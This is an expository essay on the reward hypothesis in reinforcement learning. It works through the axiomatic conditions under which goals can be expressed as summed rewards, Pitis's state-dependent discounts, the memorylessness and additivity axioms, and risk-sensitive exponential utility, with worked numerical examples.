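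The theorem concerns one environment at a time. *On Tasks and Rewards* formalizes the hypothesis in the same way, as the claim that for any task and any environment, some reward function expresses the task in that environment. Alice may therefore use different rewards in different environments. Requiring a single reward for all of them is more demanding, and Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. Bowling and colleagues do require a single reward. They define the goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, without mentioning an environment, so a reward that represents this ranking must work in every environment.

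The answer for such rankings depends on which axioms they satisfy:

| What a goal is | What the reward must do | Does a suitable reward exist? |
|---|---|---|
| One deterministic policy that depends only on the state | Make that behaviour the only optimal one | Always |
| A set of acceptable policies | Make them all optimal and every other policy worse | Not always |
| A ranking of policies | Reproduce the ranking | Not always |
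| A ranking of histories of a fixed length | Reproduce the ranking | Not always |
| A ranking of lotteries over histories | Reproduce the ranking, using rewards that may depend on the whole past | If and only if the ranking satisfies the four expected utility axioms |
| A ranking of lotteries over histories | Reproduce the ranking, using a Markov reward and a transition-dependent discount | If and only if the ranking also satisfies temporal γ-indifference |

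### What it means to think of a goal well

Even after Alice has chosen a set of acceptable policies, the phrase "well thought of" leaves open what the reward must do. Suppose a robot makes one trip in the morning and one in the evening, each by the main road or the side road, and its owner accepts any policy that uses the main road at least once. If the three acceptable policies must have equal returns, no reward expresses this set. Since "main, main" and "main, side" have equal returns, the evening choice does not affect the return. Since "main, main" and "side, main" also have equal returns, the morning choice does not affect it either. "Side, side" must therefore have the same return as the acceptable policies.

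Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker test, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for each use of the main road passes this test. Without discounting, the returns are 2 for "main, main", 1 for each mixed policy and 0 for "side, side". This reward doesn't express the owner's indifference among acceptable policies, because a robot that maximizes it always takes the main road, even though she would be just as happy with a mixture. Some sets of acceptable policies fail even the weaker test, for example if she wants the main road used exactly once.

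Abel and Ho hold that rewards get their meaning from preferences, and they extend this comparison with language to whole sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event, and two different rewards can likewise stand for the same preferences. On their account, a reward function has no meaning until someone specifies how rewards combine into a value and how values correspond to preferences.

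Their main example of a change in form that preserves meaning is *reward shaping*, the addition of intermediate rewards to speed up learning. A runner training for a marathon might reward herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for slowing down, her best plan is to slow down and improve again, over and over. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the additions must take a particular form, or they may change which behaviour is optimal. With a discount of γ, a move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

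γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to each state.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 at a point halfway to the customer and 0 everywhere else. A robot that leaves the depot for the halfway point gains 0.9. If it then turns back, it loses 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9, so the round trip gains nothing. Going on to the customer cancels the gain in the same way. If the robot instead stays at the halfway point forever, it loses 0.1 at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is also 0.9.

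The shaping therefore leaves the return of every endless history from the depot unchanged, so the ranking of all policies that run forever also stays the same. But the return of a finite history that stops at the halfway point still includes the 0.9. If this history previously tied with waiting at the depot, it now ranks higher. The two rewards therefore have the same meaning if a goal is a ranking of endless policies, but not if it is a ranking of finite histories, as it is for Bowling and colleagues.

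### Which sum, and who receives it

"Cumulative sum" could mean a total, a discounted total or a long-run average. Suppose an owner wants a robot to deliver one parcel, after which it may wait forever. A discounted reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for waiting ranks this above waiting forever without delivering. Under average reward, the two policies tie whatever rewards are chosen, provided that the robot's description of a wait doesn't record whether the parcel has arrived. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar example to prove that Markov rewards can produce some rankings of policies that average reward can't. Abel and Ho's table of goal notations lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but that can't mean average reward expresses everything a discounted Markov reward does.

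How rewards are summed also affects one of Littman's own objections, his suggestion that maximizing cumulative reward can't capture aversion to risk. A suitable reward function does exist for the owner who prefers ten certain parcels to a gamble, provided that each delivery can discount the rewards that follow it. Bowling and colleagues allow such discounts, so their single definition covers total, discounted and average reward.

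The word "received" does not specify whether the agent computes the reward from its own observations or a designer supplies it. A designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, the owner who wants deliveries spaced out can reward the robot correctly if her latest observation shows whether the previous step was a delivery, even if the robot's does not.

Requiring the reward to be scalar, meaning a single number, also excludes some goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which a scalar Markov reward can specify a set of acceptable policies. Rewards with several components can specify every set of deterministic policies.

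### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

Some applications of the hypothesis make it hard to imagine a counterexample. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied it to human morality. One example was a person who picks up litter partly because other people approve. An athlete who trains through pain seems to be avoiding reward, but on this account her reward is achieving her goals later. If defenders of the hypothesis can always propose another reward to explain an apparent counterexample, no behaviour can count against it.

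In a 2021 interview published by AIhub, the interviewer asked Sutton whether a furnace would be maximizing reward if people praised it for heating the room. A yes would establish little. A furnace that switches on when the room is cold and off when it is warm follows a deterministic policy, so it maximizes an obedience reward of +1 for doing that, just as a stone maximizes a reward for lying still.

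One could treat the hypothesis as a choice to model goals in terms of reward, which should be judged by its usefulness. The words "can be well thought of" suit this interpretation. The textbook's defence is also practical: expressing goals as rewards may seem limiting, but it has proved flexible and widely applicable.

The axiomatic reply is to test preferences instead of behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh wrote in 2022 that the adequacy of summed rewards "still remains a hypothesis", and set out to replace it with necessary and sufficient conditions. A furnace's behaviour fits countless rewards, but an owner can say how she ranks lotteries over histories, and a few answers may be enough to rule out every Markov reward with a constant discount. Two are enough for an owner who wants deliveries spaced out: she prefers "deliver" to "wait", and "deliver, wait" to "deliver, deliver".

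This works only if one first fixes the form of the reward and the description of a transition, since a defender could otherwise rescue the hypothesis by changing either.

People's choices often violate the expected utility axioms, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists have shown. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour people show in pursuing it, so a person may have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. The distinction is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since choices are also the usual evidence of what someone prefers. This defence requires a way to distinguish a mistaken choice from a goal that violates an axiom, such as asking whether the person would revise the choice after seeing that it conflicts with the axiom.

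### Do organisms' goals satisfy the axioms?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) names the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field, and calls for revising all three. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) responds from the perspective of evolutionary biology. It accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argues that living things have goals that violate the theorem's axioms.

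Their argument against completeness starts from the premise that an organism's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to replicate. They argue that evolution keeps whatever is viable and fills new niches rather than optimizing a fixed objective, and that grass and grasshoppers live so differently that there is no fact about which is better. But completeness requires only that one agent, or its designer, be able to compare that agent's possible histories, not that species be ranked. A threshold of viability provides a complete ranking, in which all histories that end in replication are equally good and better than all the rest. Ranking lotteries by the probability of replication then satisfies all four expected utility axioms.

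Hamidi and Deacon argue against independence using everyday needs such as food, warmth and the right acidity. They argue that the difficulty comes from limits, not from having many needs, which a fixed formula can combine into one number. An animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" treats risk as a constraint. Such goals can violate independence, because mixing a strategy that is too risky with a safe one may bring the overall risk within the budget and reverse a preference.

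This is the stronger argument, but it depends on the limit applying to a probability or an average. Hamidi and Deacon appeal to lethal limits, which apply to what actually happens. An animal dies when its body gets too hot, whatever its expected temperature was beforehand. A utility function can give a very low value to every history in which that happens, and ranking lotteries by average utility then satisfies independence. To show that an animal's goal violates the axiom, they would need evidence that the animal keeps its risk within a fixed limit even when a little more risk would bring much more food.

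## Pitis's case for a discount that varies by state and action, 2019

Most learning algorithms use one constant discount factor, which works well for games and other narrow tasks. Pitis argued in 2019 that nobody had shown that a constant discount suits preferences in general. From seven axioms for rational planning, he derived rewards and discounts that may both depend on the agent's state and action. The preferences in his opening example satisfy all seven axioms, but no constant discount can represent them.

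### The cliff example

An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and at each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it can't climb back up. Here are the utilities of seven routes, next to the values they get if the discount is always 0.9:

| Starting path | Route | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | stay forever | 100 | 100 |
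| middle | jump to low | 80 | 80 |
| middle | stay one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| high | jump to middle, then to low | 70 | 70 |
| high | stay one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| high | stay forever | 50 | −30 |
| middle | stay forever | 0 | −20 |

The first five utilities fix the reward of every action. Staying low must earn 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10. A jump from middle to low must earn 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10, and a jump from high to middle must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying high for a step must earn 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and staying in the middle for a step must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An agent that stays high forever therefore collects −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30, and one that stays in the middle forever collects −20. Neither total matches the utility assigned to that path, and the two totals are in the wrong order.

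Changing the discount factor doesn't help. For any γ below 1, the reward for staying high must be 60 − 70γ and the reward for staying in the middle must be 70 − 80γ, which is larger by 10 − 10γ. Dividing this by 1 − γ gives the difference in value between the two paths, so the middle path is always worth 10 more than the high path, when it should be worth 50 less.

An agent never chooses between these two routes, because they start in different places, but the same error affects the choice of an agent that starts high. Under the rewards and discounts that Pitis goes on to propose, jumping to the middle and staying there is worth −2, compared with 50 for staying high. With γ = 0.9, jumping is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, more than the −30 for staying high.

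On the high path, jumping down immediately is better than staying forever by 20, and waiting one step first reduces this advantage to 10. On the middle path, waiting one step reduces the advantage from 80 to 70. The delay preserves half of the advantage on the high path and seven eighths on the middle path, but a constant discount would preserve the same fraction on both.

These fractions are the discounts. For staying high, the equations 50 = r + 50Γ and 60 = r + 70Γ have the single solution Γ = 0.5 and r = 25. For staying in the middle, the solution is Γ = 0.875 and r = 0. The seven utilities do not fully determine the discounts and rewards for the other three actions, and Pitis gives each a discount of 0.9, with rewards of 10 for staying low, −10 for jumping to low and −2 for jumping to the middle.

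This assumes that the state records only which path the agent is on. If rewards could depend on how long the agent had been on that path, a constant discount could reproduce the utilities too.

### Why rank prospects

Pitis ranks *prospects*, rather than histories or policies. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, and it stands for everything that might happen when the agent follows that policy from that state.

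Pitis avoids histories because they don't show the risks the agent took. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a busy road against the lights and arrives early. Its owner may prefer this history to a slower one if she judges the outcome, but prefer the slower one if she judges the decision. To judge the decision, she would have to guess what the robot would have done if a car had come. Without a rule about which judgement counts, she could strictly prefer each history to the other. This matters in practice because some methods train agents on people's comparisons of recorded behaviour.

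Ranking policies alone doesn't work either, because driving fast may be better than driving slowly on a dry road but worse on an icy one. A prospect includes the starting state, which removes this ambiguity as long as the ranking doesn't also depend on the time or on what happened earlier. Pitis assumes it depends on neither, and describes how to enlarge the state when this assumption fails.

Preferences over prospects are harder to ask about, because an agent only ever chooses between prospects that begin in its current state, while the axioms require a ranking of prospects with different starting states too. Pitis imagines a chooser behind a veil of ignorance, who doesn't yet know her starting state. He argues that a designer who sets an agent's initial internal state is roughly in this position, but concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences over prospects.

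### Three more axioms

The first four axioms are the expected utility axioms, applied to lotteries over prospects. In the other three, s is a state, a is an action, Π and Ω are policies, aΠ means "take action a, then follow Π", and T(s,a) is the lottery over next states that results from taking a in s.

*Irrelevance of unrealizable actions* requires indifference between (s, Π) and (s, Ω) if both policies produce the same random process from s. For example, if an agent starts on the low path, two policies that differ only in what to do on the high path are equally good. Pitis (2023) made this axiom unnecessary in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* by defining a prospect as the random process itself.

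*Dynamic consistency* applies to two plans that start with the same action a in state s and then follow Π or Ω. The agent must prefer the plan that continues with Π exactly when it would prefer Π to Ω with its starting state drawn from T(s,a). It therefore ranks its later plans the same way just before it acts and just after it acts, but before it sees which state it has reached. Once it sees the state, the plan that is better on average may turn out to be worse in that state.

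*Horizon continuity* requires that, as n grows, the utility of following Π for n steps and then Ω approaches the utility of following Π forever. On the high path, staying for one, two or three steps before jumping down is worth 60, 55 or 52.5. These values approach 50, the value of staying forever.

By the uniqueness argument that gave the affine recursion, the first six axioms yield a similar equation for prospects, which Pitis calls a Bellman relation:

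U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′, Π)].

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over T(s,a), and Γ(s,a) is positive. The derivation doesn't use horizon continuity, which only adds that the discounts must eventually shrink the weight of the distant future. An ordinary Markov decision process with a constant discount below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but the cliff example shows that the axioms don't imply a constant discount.

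The proof treats a policy that tosses a coin later as the same as a lottery held now between two policies. The woman who wants her exam result early would distinguish them, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. This is true even though prospects, like temporal lotteries, leave all uncertainty unresolved.

The theorem also limits how much a near miss can matter. Applying the relation repeatedly shows that a prospect's utility is the average of the discounted reward totals of the histories it might produce. The risk of crossing against the lights can still count, because R(s,a) depends on the action and not on its outcome, so the owner can penalize every such crossing whether or not a car comes. But each history then has a definite discounted total, so she could have ranked histories in the first place.

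### Discounts above 1

Pitis rejects Meyer and Epstein's cap of 1 on the discount because it relies on a ranking of sequences that may be impossible. In chess, for example, a player can't make the same pawn move over and over, so nobody has to evaluate a game in which that happens.

A discount above 1 can also be harmless when repetition is possible but becomes unlikely fast enough. Suppose the high path is slippery, so that an agent trying to stay on it slides down to the middle half of the time. Let the discount for trying to stay high be 1.2 instead of 0.5, with the reward still 25. Consider an agent that always tries to stay high and jumps to the low path if it slips. From the middle, the rest of its route is worth 80, so

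U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6U,

which gives U = 182.5. The utility is finite because the discount of 1.2 multiplies a one-half chance of still being on the path, so each further step high counts for only 0.6 times as much as the one before. An agent that first slips on its fiftieth step gets about 1.9 million, but the probability of this is less than one in a quadrillion.

The utility in this example is finite only because the path is so slippery. If the agent slipped one time in ten, the factor would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 and the utility would be infinite. Whether a discount above 1 is acceptable therefore depends on the environment as well as the goal. That fits Pitis's framework, where prospects belong to a particular environment, but it would be awkward for Bowling and colleagues, who define goals before any environment is given. They restrict the discount to values from 0 to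 1.

### A constant discount that finds the best policy

Even when no constant discount fits a person's preferences, one can still lead an agent to the best policy. Let U*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let U*(s′) be the utility of acting optimally from s′. For any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines the reward

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)].

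Adding the discounted future back in gives U*(s,a) again, so the best action in each state remains the best, and its value equals its true utility. Pitis calls the result the *optimizing MDP* (Markov decision process) and proves that there is exactly one for each γ. The rewards of −3 and −2 in the cliff example come from this formula with γ = 0.9. They correctly lead the agent down to the low path as quickly as possible.

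To write this reward, a designer must already know the utility of acting optimally from every state. If γ is 0, the reward is U*(s,a), and the agent doesn't need to plan. The formula also uses the probabilities of the next states, so a change in the environment generally requires a new reward. This approach therefore shares some of the drawbacks of rewarding an agent for following a prescribed policy, although it ranks single mistakes correctly if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

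With the constant discount, longer departures from the optimal policy can be ranked in the wrong order, as staying high and staying in the middle are. This doesn't matter to an agent that finds the optimal policy. But an agent on the high path that never discovers it can jump from middle to low will move to the middle and stay there, for a utility of −2, when staying high would have given it 50. Pitis takes this danger seriously because people, the only general-purpose agents he knows of, often fall short of the optimum.

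He also derives the exact size of the error. For a policy of staying in one state forever, where staying has the true discount Γ, his formula reduces to

U = V + (γ − Γ)(V* − V)/(1 − Γ),

where V is the value of the policy in the optimizing MDP and V* is the best value available from the same state. Staying high and staying in the middle both have a V that is 100 below V*. The correction for staying high is 0.4 × 100/0.5 = 80, which raises −30 to 50. For staying in the middle it is 0.025 × 100/0.125 = 20, which raises −20 to 0. The true losses from not acting optimally are therefore 20 and 80, although the optimizing MDP puts both at 100. Someone comparing two imperfect agents by their values in the optimizing MDP could easily pick the wrong one.

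### White's practical route to a similar form

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a discount γ(s,a,s′), from 0 to 1, that depends on the state, the action and the next state. White's reasons were practical, since researchers treated tasks that end and tasks that go on forever as separate cases, often with separate algorithms and proofs. A discount of 0 on a transition ends the return there, so one formalism can cover both.

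One of White's examples has three states in a row. The agent loses 1 at every step, and an episode ends when it moves right from the third state, which takes it back to the first. Setting that transition's discount to 0 is enough to mark the ending. If the 0 were attached to the first state instead, moving left into it from the second state would also cut off the return, as if the episode had ended.

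In a simulated taxi task, White compared ways of treating the pick-up as an intermediate goal. The taxi was penalized 1 at almost every step and a little more for each turn, and the turning penalty doubled when it carried a passenger. With a discount of 0 at the pick-up, the taxi's route did not account for which way it would face afterwards, and the trip's total penalty was 8. With a discount of 0.1, the route accounted for the later turns, and the total penalty was 7.7. When the zero discount depended only on the taxi being at the pick-up point with a passenger aboard, the taxi kept returning there and never delivered anyone.

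Here the total cost of the trip measures success, and the discount is a tool for reducing that cost. White notes that planning with a constant discount should in theory have found the same route, but numerical imprecision prevented this. The experiment is therefore evidence that a varying discount can make planning easier, whereas the cliff example concerns goals that a constant discount can't express.

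Pitis describes his result as a justification for a slight generalization of White's formalism, because it allows discounts above 1. But it is narrower in another respect, because Γ(s,a) can't depend on the next state. Suppose it could, and an action leads with equal probability to state 1, with a discount of 1, or state 2, with a discount of 0.1. Plan Π is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while plan Ω is worth 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Before the action, Π is worth 0.5 and Ω is worth 0.1. Just after the action, before the agent sees which state it reached, Π is worth 0.5 on average and Ω is worth 1. The ranking reverses, which violates dynamic consistency. If every action has only one possible result, the two formalisms don't differ in this way.

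### Later algorithms and tests

White proved convergence results for discounts of at most 1, and Pitis left the more general case to future work. The economists Stachurski and Zhang (2019) studied the same problem in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*. They allow the discount to exceed 1 at times, provided that the expected product of the discounts over some number of periods is below 1 from every starting point. Under this condition, standard planning methods still find an optimal policy. Their discount depends only on conditions outside the agent's control, such as interest rates. When real interest rates are negative, as they have been about a third of the time in long historical records, the corresponding discount is above 1.

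The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) extends these results to discounts that depend on the agent's own state and action. Each policy has a matrix whose entries are its transition probabilities multiplied by their discounts. If the powers of this matrix shrink to zero for every policy, an optimal policy exists and the standard planning algorithms converge. Pitis had shown that his axioms imply this shrinking when there are finitely many states and the utilities of different policies vary enough. Together, the two results largely answer the question he left open, at least for planning with known probabilities.

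Learning algorithms can have trouble with a discount of exactly 1. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses varying discounts for goals such as repeatedly returning to a charging station. Each visit to the station earns a small reward and discounts the future slightly, while other steps discount it much less. For example, if a visit earns 0.01 with a discount of 0.99 and other steps barely discount the future, endless visits add up to nearly 1, but ten visits to only about 0.1. As the discounts approach 1 in the right proportion, a policy's value approaches its probability of achieving the goal.

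Many researchers went further and set the discount between visits to exactly 1. Xuan (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, shows that the recursion may then have several solutions. In a loop with no reward and a discount of 1, it reduces to V = V, which every number satisfies, although the correct value of looping forever is 0. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives an example in which early luck inflates an estimate and the learning algorithm settles on the wrong values. Xuan fixes the value at 0 wherever the agent is trapped and can no longer achieve the goal. If the agent can leave the loop, horizon continuity already rules the case out, because looping for n steps and then leaving for something worth 1 is worth 1 however large n is, while looping forever is worth 0.

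Discounts are hard to choose even without such loops, because small changes have large effects. Raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by 11%. Pitis suggests that it may be easier to ask how much total weight a policy gives to each state. In the cliff example, staying high forever gives the high path a total weight of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so a reward of 25 per step gives a value of 2 × 25 = 50.

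Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, used a neural network to set a discount between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. A network trained to reduce the error in the agent's value predictions can do so without learning anything about the task, because the discount multiplies one of those predictions. In one test, a network trained this way set almost the same discount everywhere. Wang and colleagues instead trained it to match rewards summed over several steps using a separate reference discount. On a simulated humanoid robot, this raised the average total reward of one standard algorithm from about 5,370 to 6,910. The method also beat the constant-discount version in a four-week trial on a logistics company's recommendation system. As in White's taxi task, the discount was an aid to learning, and the experiments did not measure whether it matched anyone's preferences.

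## Memorylessness and the reward multiplier, 2022

Pitis's theorem requires a ranking of prospects and three axioms beyond expected utility. In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtained a similar result from a ranking of lotteries over finite histories and one extra axiom. They also worked out what else a goal must satisfy for an undiscounted sum of rewards to be enough.

### One extra axiom

Their setting is a *controlled Markov process*, a Markov decision process without rewards. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. The axioms depend on the transition probabilities only because these determine which histories are possible.

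*Memorylessness* requires that, for every history h that ends in a state s, and all lotteries A and B over histories that start from s,

h·A ≽ h·B if and only if A ≽ B.

This is stationarity restricted to continuations that can actually follow. The affine argument, applied to one state at a time, then gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where m(t) is a positive number that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the *reward multiplier*. A process with rewards and multipliers of this kind is an *affine-reward Markov decision process*. The rewards are unique up to a positive factor. The multipliers are unique too, except after a transition that makes every possible continuation as good as stopping, where any multiplier will do. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, later restated the axiom to allow a multiplier of 0 for terminal events.

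Unlike Pitis's discount, the multiplier can depend on the next state. Pitis's dynamic consistency applies to plans compared before the agent sees which state its action led to, whereas memorylessness applies only to plans compared from a known state.

Memorylessness still permits some odd rankings, in which one history is worse than another despite having a better first half and a better second half. Suppose a robot takes a fast or a slow road to a depot, where it collects a large or a small parcel. The fast road has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.2, and the slow road has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The large parcel has a reward of 10, and the small one has a reward of 4. The fast road is better on its own, and the large parcel is better after either road. But "fast, large" is worth 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, while "slow, small" is worth 1 + 1 × 4 = 5.

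### Additivity

A stronger axiom, *additivity*, excludes such cases. Let g and h be histories that end in the same state, let A and B be lotteries that start from it, and let C and D be any lotteries. Additivity requires that, for every probability p,

p(g·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(g·B) + (1 − p)D

if and only if the same holds with h in place of g. If C and D are the same, independence removes them, and taking h to be the empty history leaves memorylessness. If they differ, they measure how strongly the person prefers A to B, by how much better D must be than C to make up for getting B. Under memorylessness, the past can't change which continuation is better. Under additivity, it can't change by how much.

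The proof that this forces every multiplier to be 1 takes only a few lines. Let t be a transition, let h be a continuation with u(h) ≠ 0, and let ε be the empty history. An even chance of h or ε is as good as itself:

½h + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½h.

By additivity, putting t before the first history on each side preserves the indifference:

½(t·h) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½h.

In terms of utility, the left side is ½(r(t) + m(t)u(h)) and the right side is ½(r(t) + u(h)). Equating them gives m(t)u(h) = u(h), so m(t) = 1. The utility of a history is then the sum of its rewards. Conversely, any ranking by expected sums is additive, because replacing g with h changes both sides by the same amount.

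Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a condition from Meyer's 1976 work can replace additivity if one also assumes memorylessness. The condition requires indifference between the matched and hedged lotteries of the lean-and-rich example, for beginnings of any length. Applying it to single-transition beginnings makes the multiplier constant, and allowing one beginning to be empty makes that constant 1.

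A constant discount of 0.9 therefore violates additivity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave discounting out because one can simulate it by giving the process a chance of ending after each step. But this changes the environment and not the owner's preferences, so if she wants her parcels early, an undiscounted sum still can't represent her ranking.

### When only the result counts

*Path-obliviousness* describes goals for which only the result counts, as in chess, rather than the whole performance, as in gymnastics. It strengthens additivity by letting one replace entire histories, including their starting state, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same. Two histories g and h with the same start and end must then be equally good, because if g were better than h, exchanging them would make h better than g.

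If every state can be reached from some state s₀, the utility of a history from s to s′ is

φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ is a potential, as in reward shaping with γ = 1, though here it expresses the whole goal. To construct φ, set φ(s₀) to 0 and let φ(s) be the utility of any history from s₀ to s. The choice of history doesn't matter, because they all tie.

| Axiom added to the four | Utility | Numbers to specify |
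|---|---|---|
| None | u(h), with no further structure | One per history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h) for the history t·h | Two per transition |
| Additivity | Sum of the rewards | One per transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | One per state |

A path-oblivious owner doesn't mind delays, since a robot that wanders off and returns to the same state has gained and lost nothing. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh list freestyle swimming with chess as path-oblivious, but a race depends on time, so swimming qualifies only if the state includes the clock. Gymnastics would also qualify if the state included the judges' marks so far. Any additive goal becomes path-oblivious once the state records the running total.

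### Policies that need no memory

Memorylessness is enough to let an agent ignore its past, even when the multipliers are not 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless history as the limit of the utilities of its first n transitions, and the value of a policy as its expected utility. They assume that this value exists for every policy from every state. If the agent has reached state s by way of a history h, and g is what happens next, its total utility is

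u(h) + m(h)u(g),

where m(h) is the product of the multipliers along h. The agent can no longer change u(h), and m(h) is positive, so the best continuation is whatever would be best for an agent starting in s. They conclude that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. To construct it, they take the first action of an optimal policy from each state.

The argument assumes that each state has an optimal policy. An agent that earns 1 − 1/t for acting at step t has no optimal policy, although every policy has a value and the state can record the step number. The construction can also fail when optimal policies tie. If an agent can loop for zero reward before leaving for a reward of 1, "loop once, then leave" is optimal, but an agent that repeatedly takes that policy's first action never leaves. Choosing "leave now", which is also optimal, avoids this.

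### Caution as a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh left open which important goals are memoryless but not additive. Operations researchers had been studying one for fifty years. Let R(h) be the total money a history brings in, and let

u(h) = 1 − exp(−λR(h)),

where λ is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. The overview *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) credits the first studies of this exponential criterion to Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972 and Stratton Jaquette in 1976. The owner who values n parcels at 1 − 0.9^n is one example.

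If a transition t brings in r, the exponential of the new total is exp(−λr) times that of the old one, so

u(t·h) = (1 − exp(−λr)) + exp(−λr)u(h).

This is the affine recursion, with reward 1 − exp(−λr) and multiplier exp(−λr). Take λ = 0.1, with amounts in euros:

| Transition | Money | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 5 | 0.393 | 0.607 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pay a fine | −5 | −0.649 | 1.649 |

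Two deliveries have a utility of 0.393 + 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.632, which equals 1 − exp(−1). A fine followed by a delivery has a utility of −0.649 + 1.649 × 0.393 = 0, because the money cancels. A loss gives a multiplier above 1 because money matters more to this owner when she has less of it. Bowling and colleagues cap the discount at 1, so their main theorem excludes an owner who might pay fines. They prove separately that relaxing the cap brings their axiom into line with memorylessness.

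The goal isn't additive. If t and h in the proof above are both a delivery, additivity requires indifference between an even chance of two deliveries or none, worth 0.316 to her, and one certain delivery, worth 0.393. No assignment of undiscounted rewards can express her preference for the certain delivery. A constant discount can't represent her goal either, because the multipliers are unique and differ between waiting and delivering.

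This owner's goal also shows why additivity is hard to recognize. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest interpreting additivity to mean that if some parts of a history are fixed, one can ignore them and optimize each of the others separately. They warn that a goal can meet this condition without being additive, and hers does. When the risks in two parts are independent, the average of exp(−λR) is the product of the averages for each part, so she does best by minimizing each average separately.

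Exponential utility is nearly the only form of caution about a total that memorylessness allows. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that among continuous criteria that depend only on the undiscounted total, backward planning is exact only for the average and for exponential utilities. The core of the proof is a condition equivalent to memorylessness for totals. Let f(x) be the utility of a total x, and let c(k) be the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or k. The indifference must survive if the person has already earned x:

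½f(x) + ½f(x + k) = f(x + c(k)).

Differentiating twice with respect to k and setting k to 0 gives f″(x) = 4c″(0)f′(x). The ratio of f″ to f′ is therefore constant, so f is linear or exponential.

So a memoryless owner who cares only about the total can't become more willing to take risks as she gets richer. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, expect most people to become more willing. In their example, people choose between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150 or nothing. They take the €50 when they have earned nothing, but gamble when they already have €1,000.

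Discounting the money breaks the recursion. With λ = 0.1, the owner prefers a sure €7 to an even chance of €50 or nothing, with expected utilities of 0.503 and 0.497. Suppose she also discounts money by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the robot waits one step first. The amounts shrink to €6.30 and €45, and she now prefers the gamble, by 0.494 to 0.467. Waiting has reversed her preference, which violates memorylessness. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the best policy can then change over time even if the state doesn't. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states, the best policy eventually stops changing.

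*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about risk. It proves that if two Markov rewards with the same constant discount of at least 0.5 rank all infinite histories the same way, the return of one is a rescaling of the return of the other. So no Markov reward has a return equal to an exponential utility of another's return. The result assumes a constant discount, so it doesn't apply to an owner whose multipliers vary by transition.

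### Learning a reward from people's choices

Many methods learn a reward by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. *SP3O* (2026) points out that most assume people prefer the clip with the higher undiscounted sum of rewards. Fitting such a reward assumes additivity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, makes the same assumption.

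With the cautious owner, the error can go unnoticed. If she compares only histories that are certain to happen, she always prefers the one that earns more, so a reward equal to the money fits all her answers. But an agent trained on this reward prefers an even chance of three deliveries or none to one certain delivery, since 1.5 is more than 1, while she prefers the certain delivery, by 0.393 to 0.388. Only choices under risk can reveal the multiplier. Watching her act wouldn't help if her actions had certain results, because Lazzati and Metelli prove that attitudes to risk then make no difference to the best behaviour.

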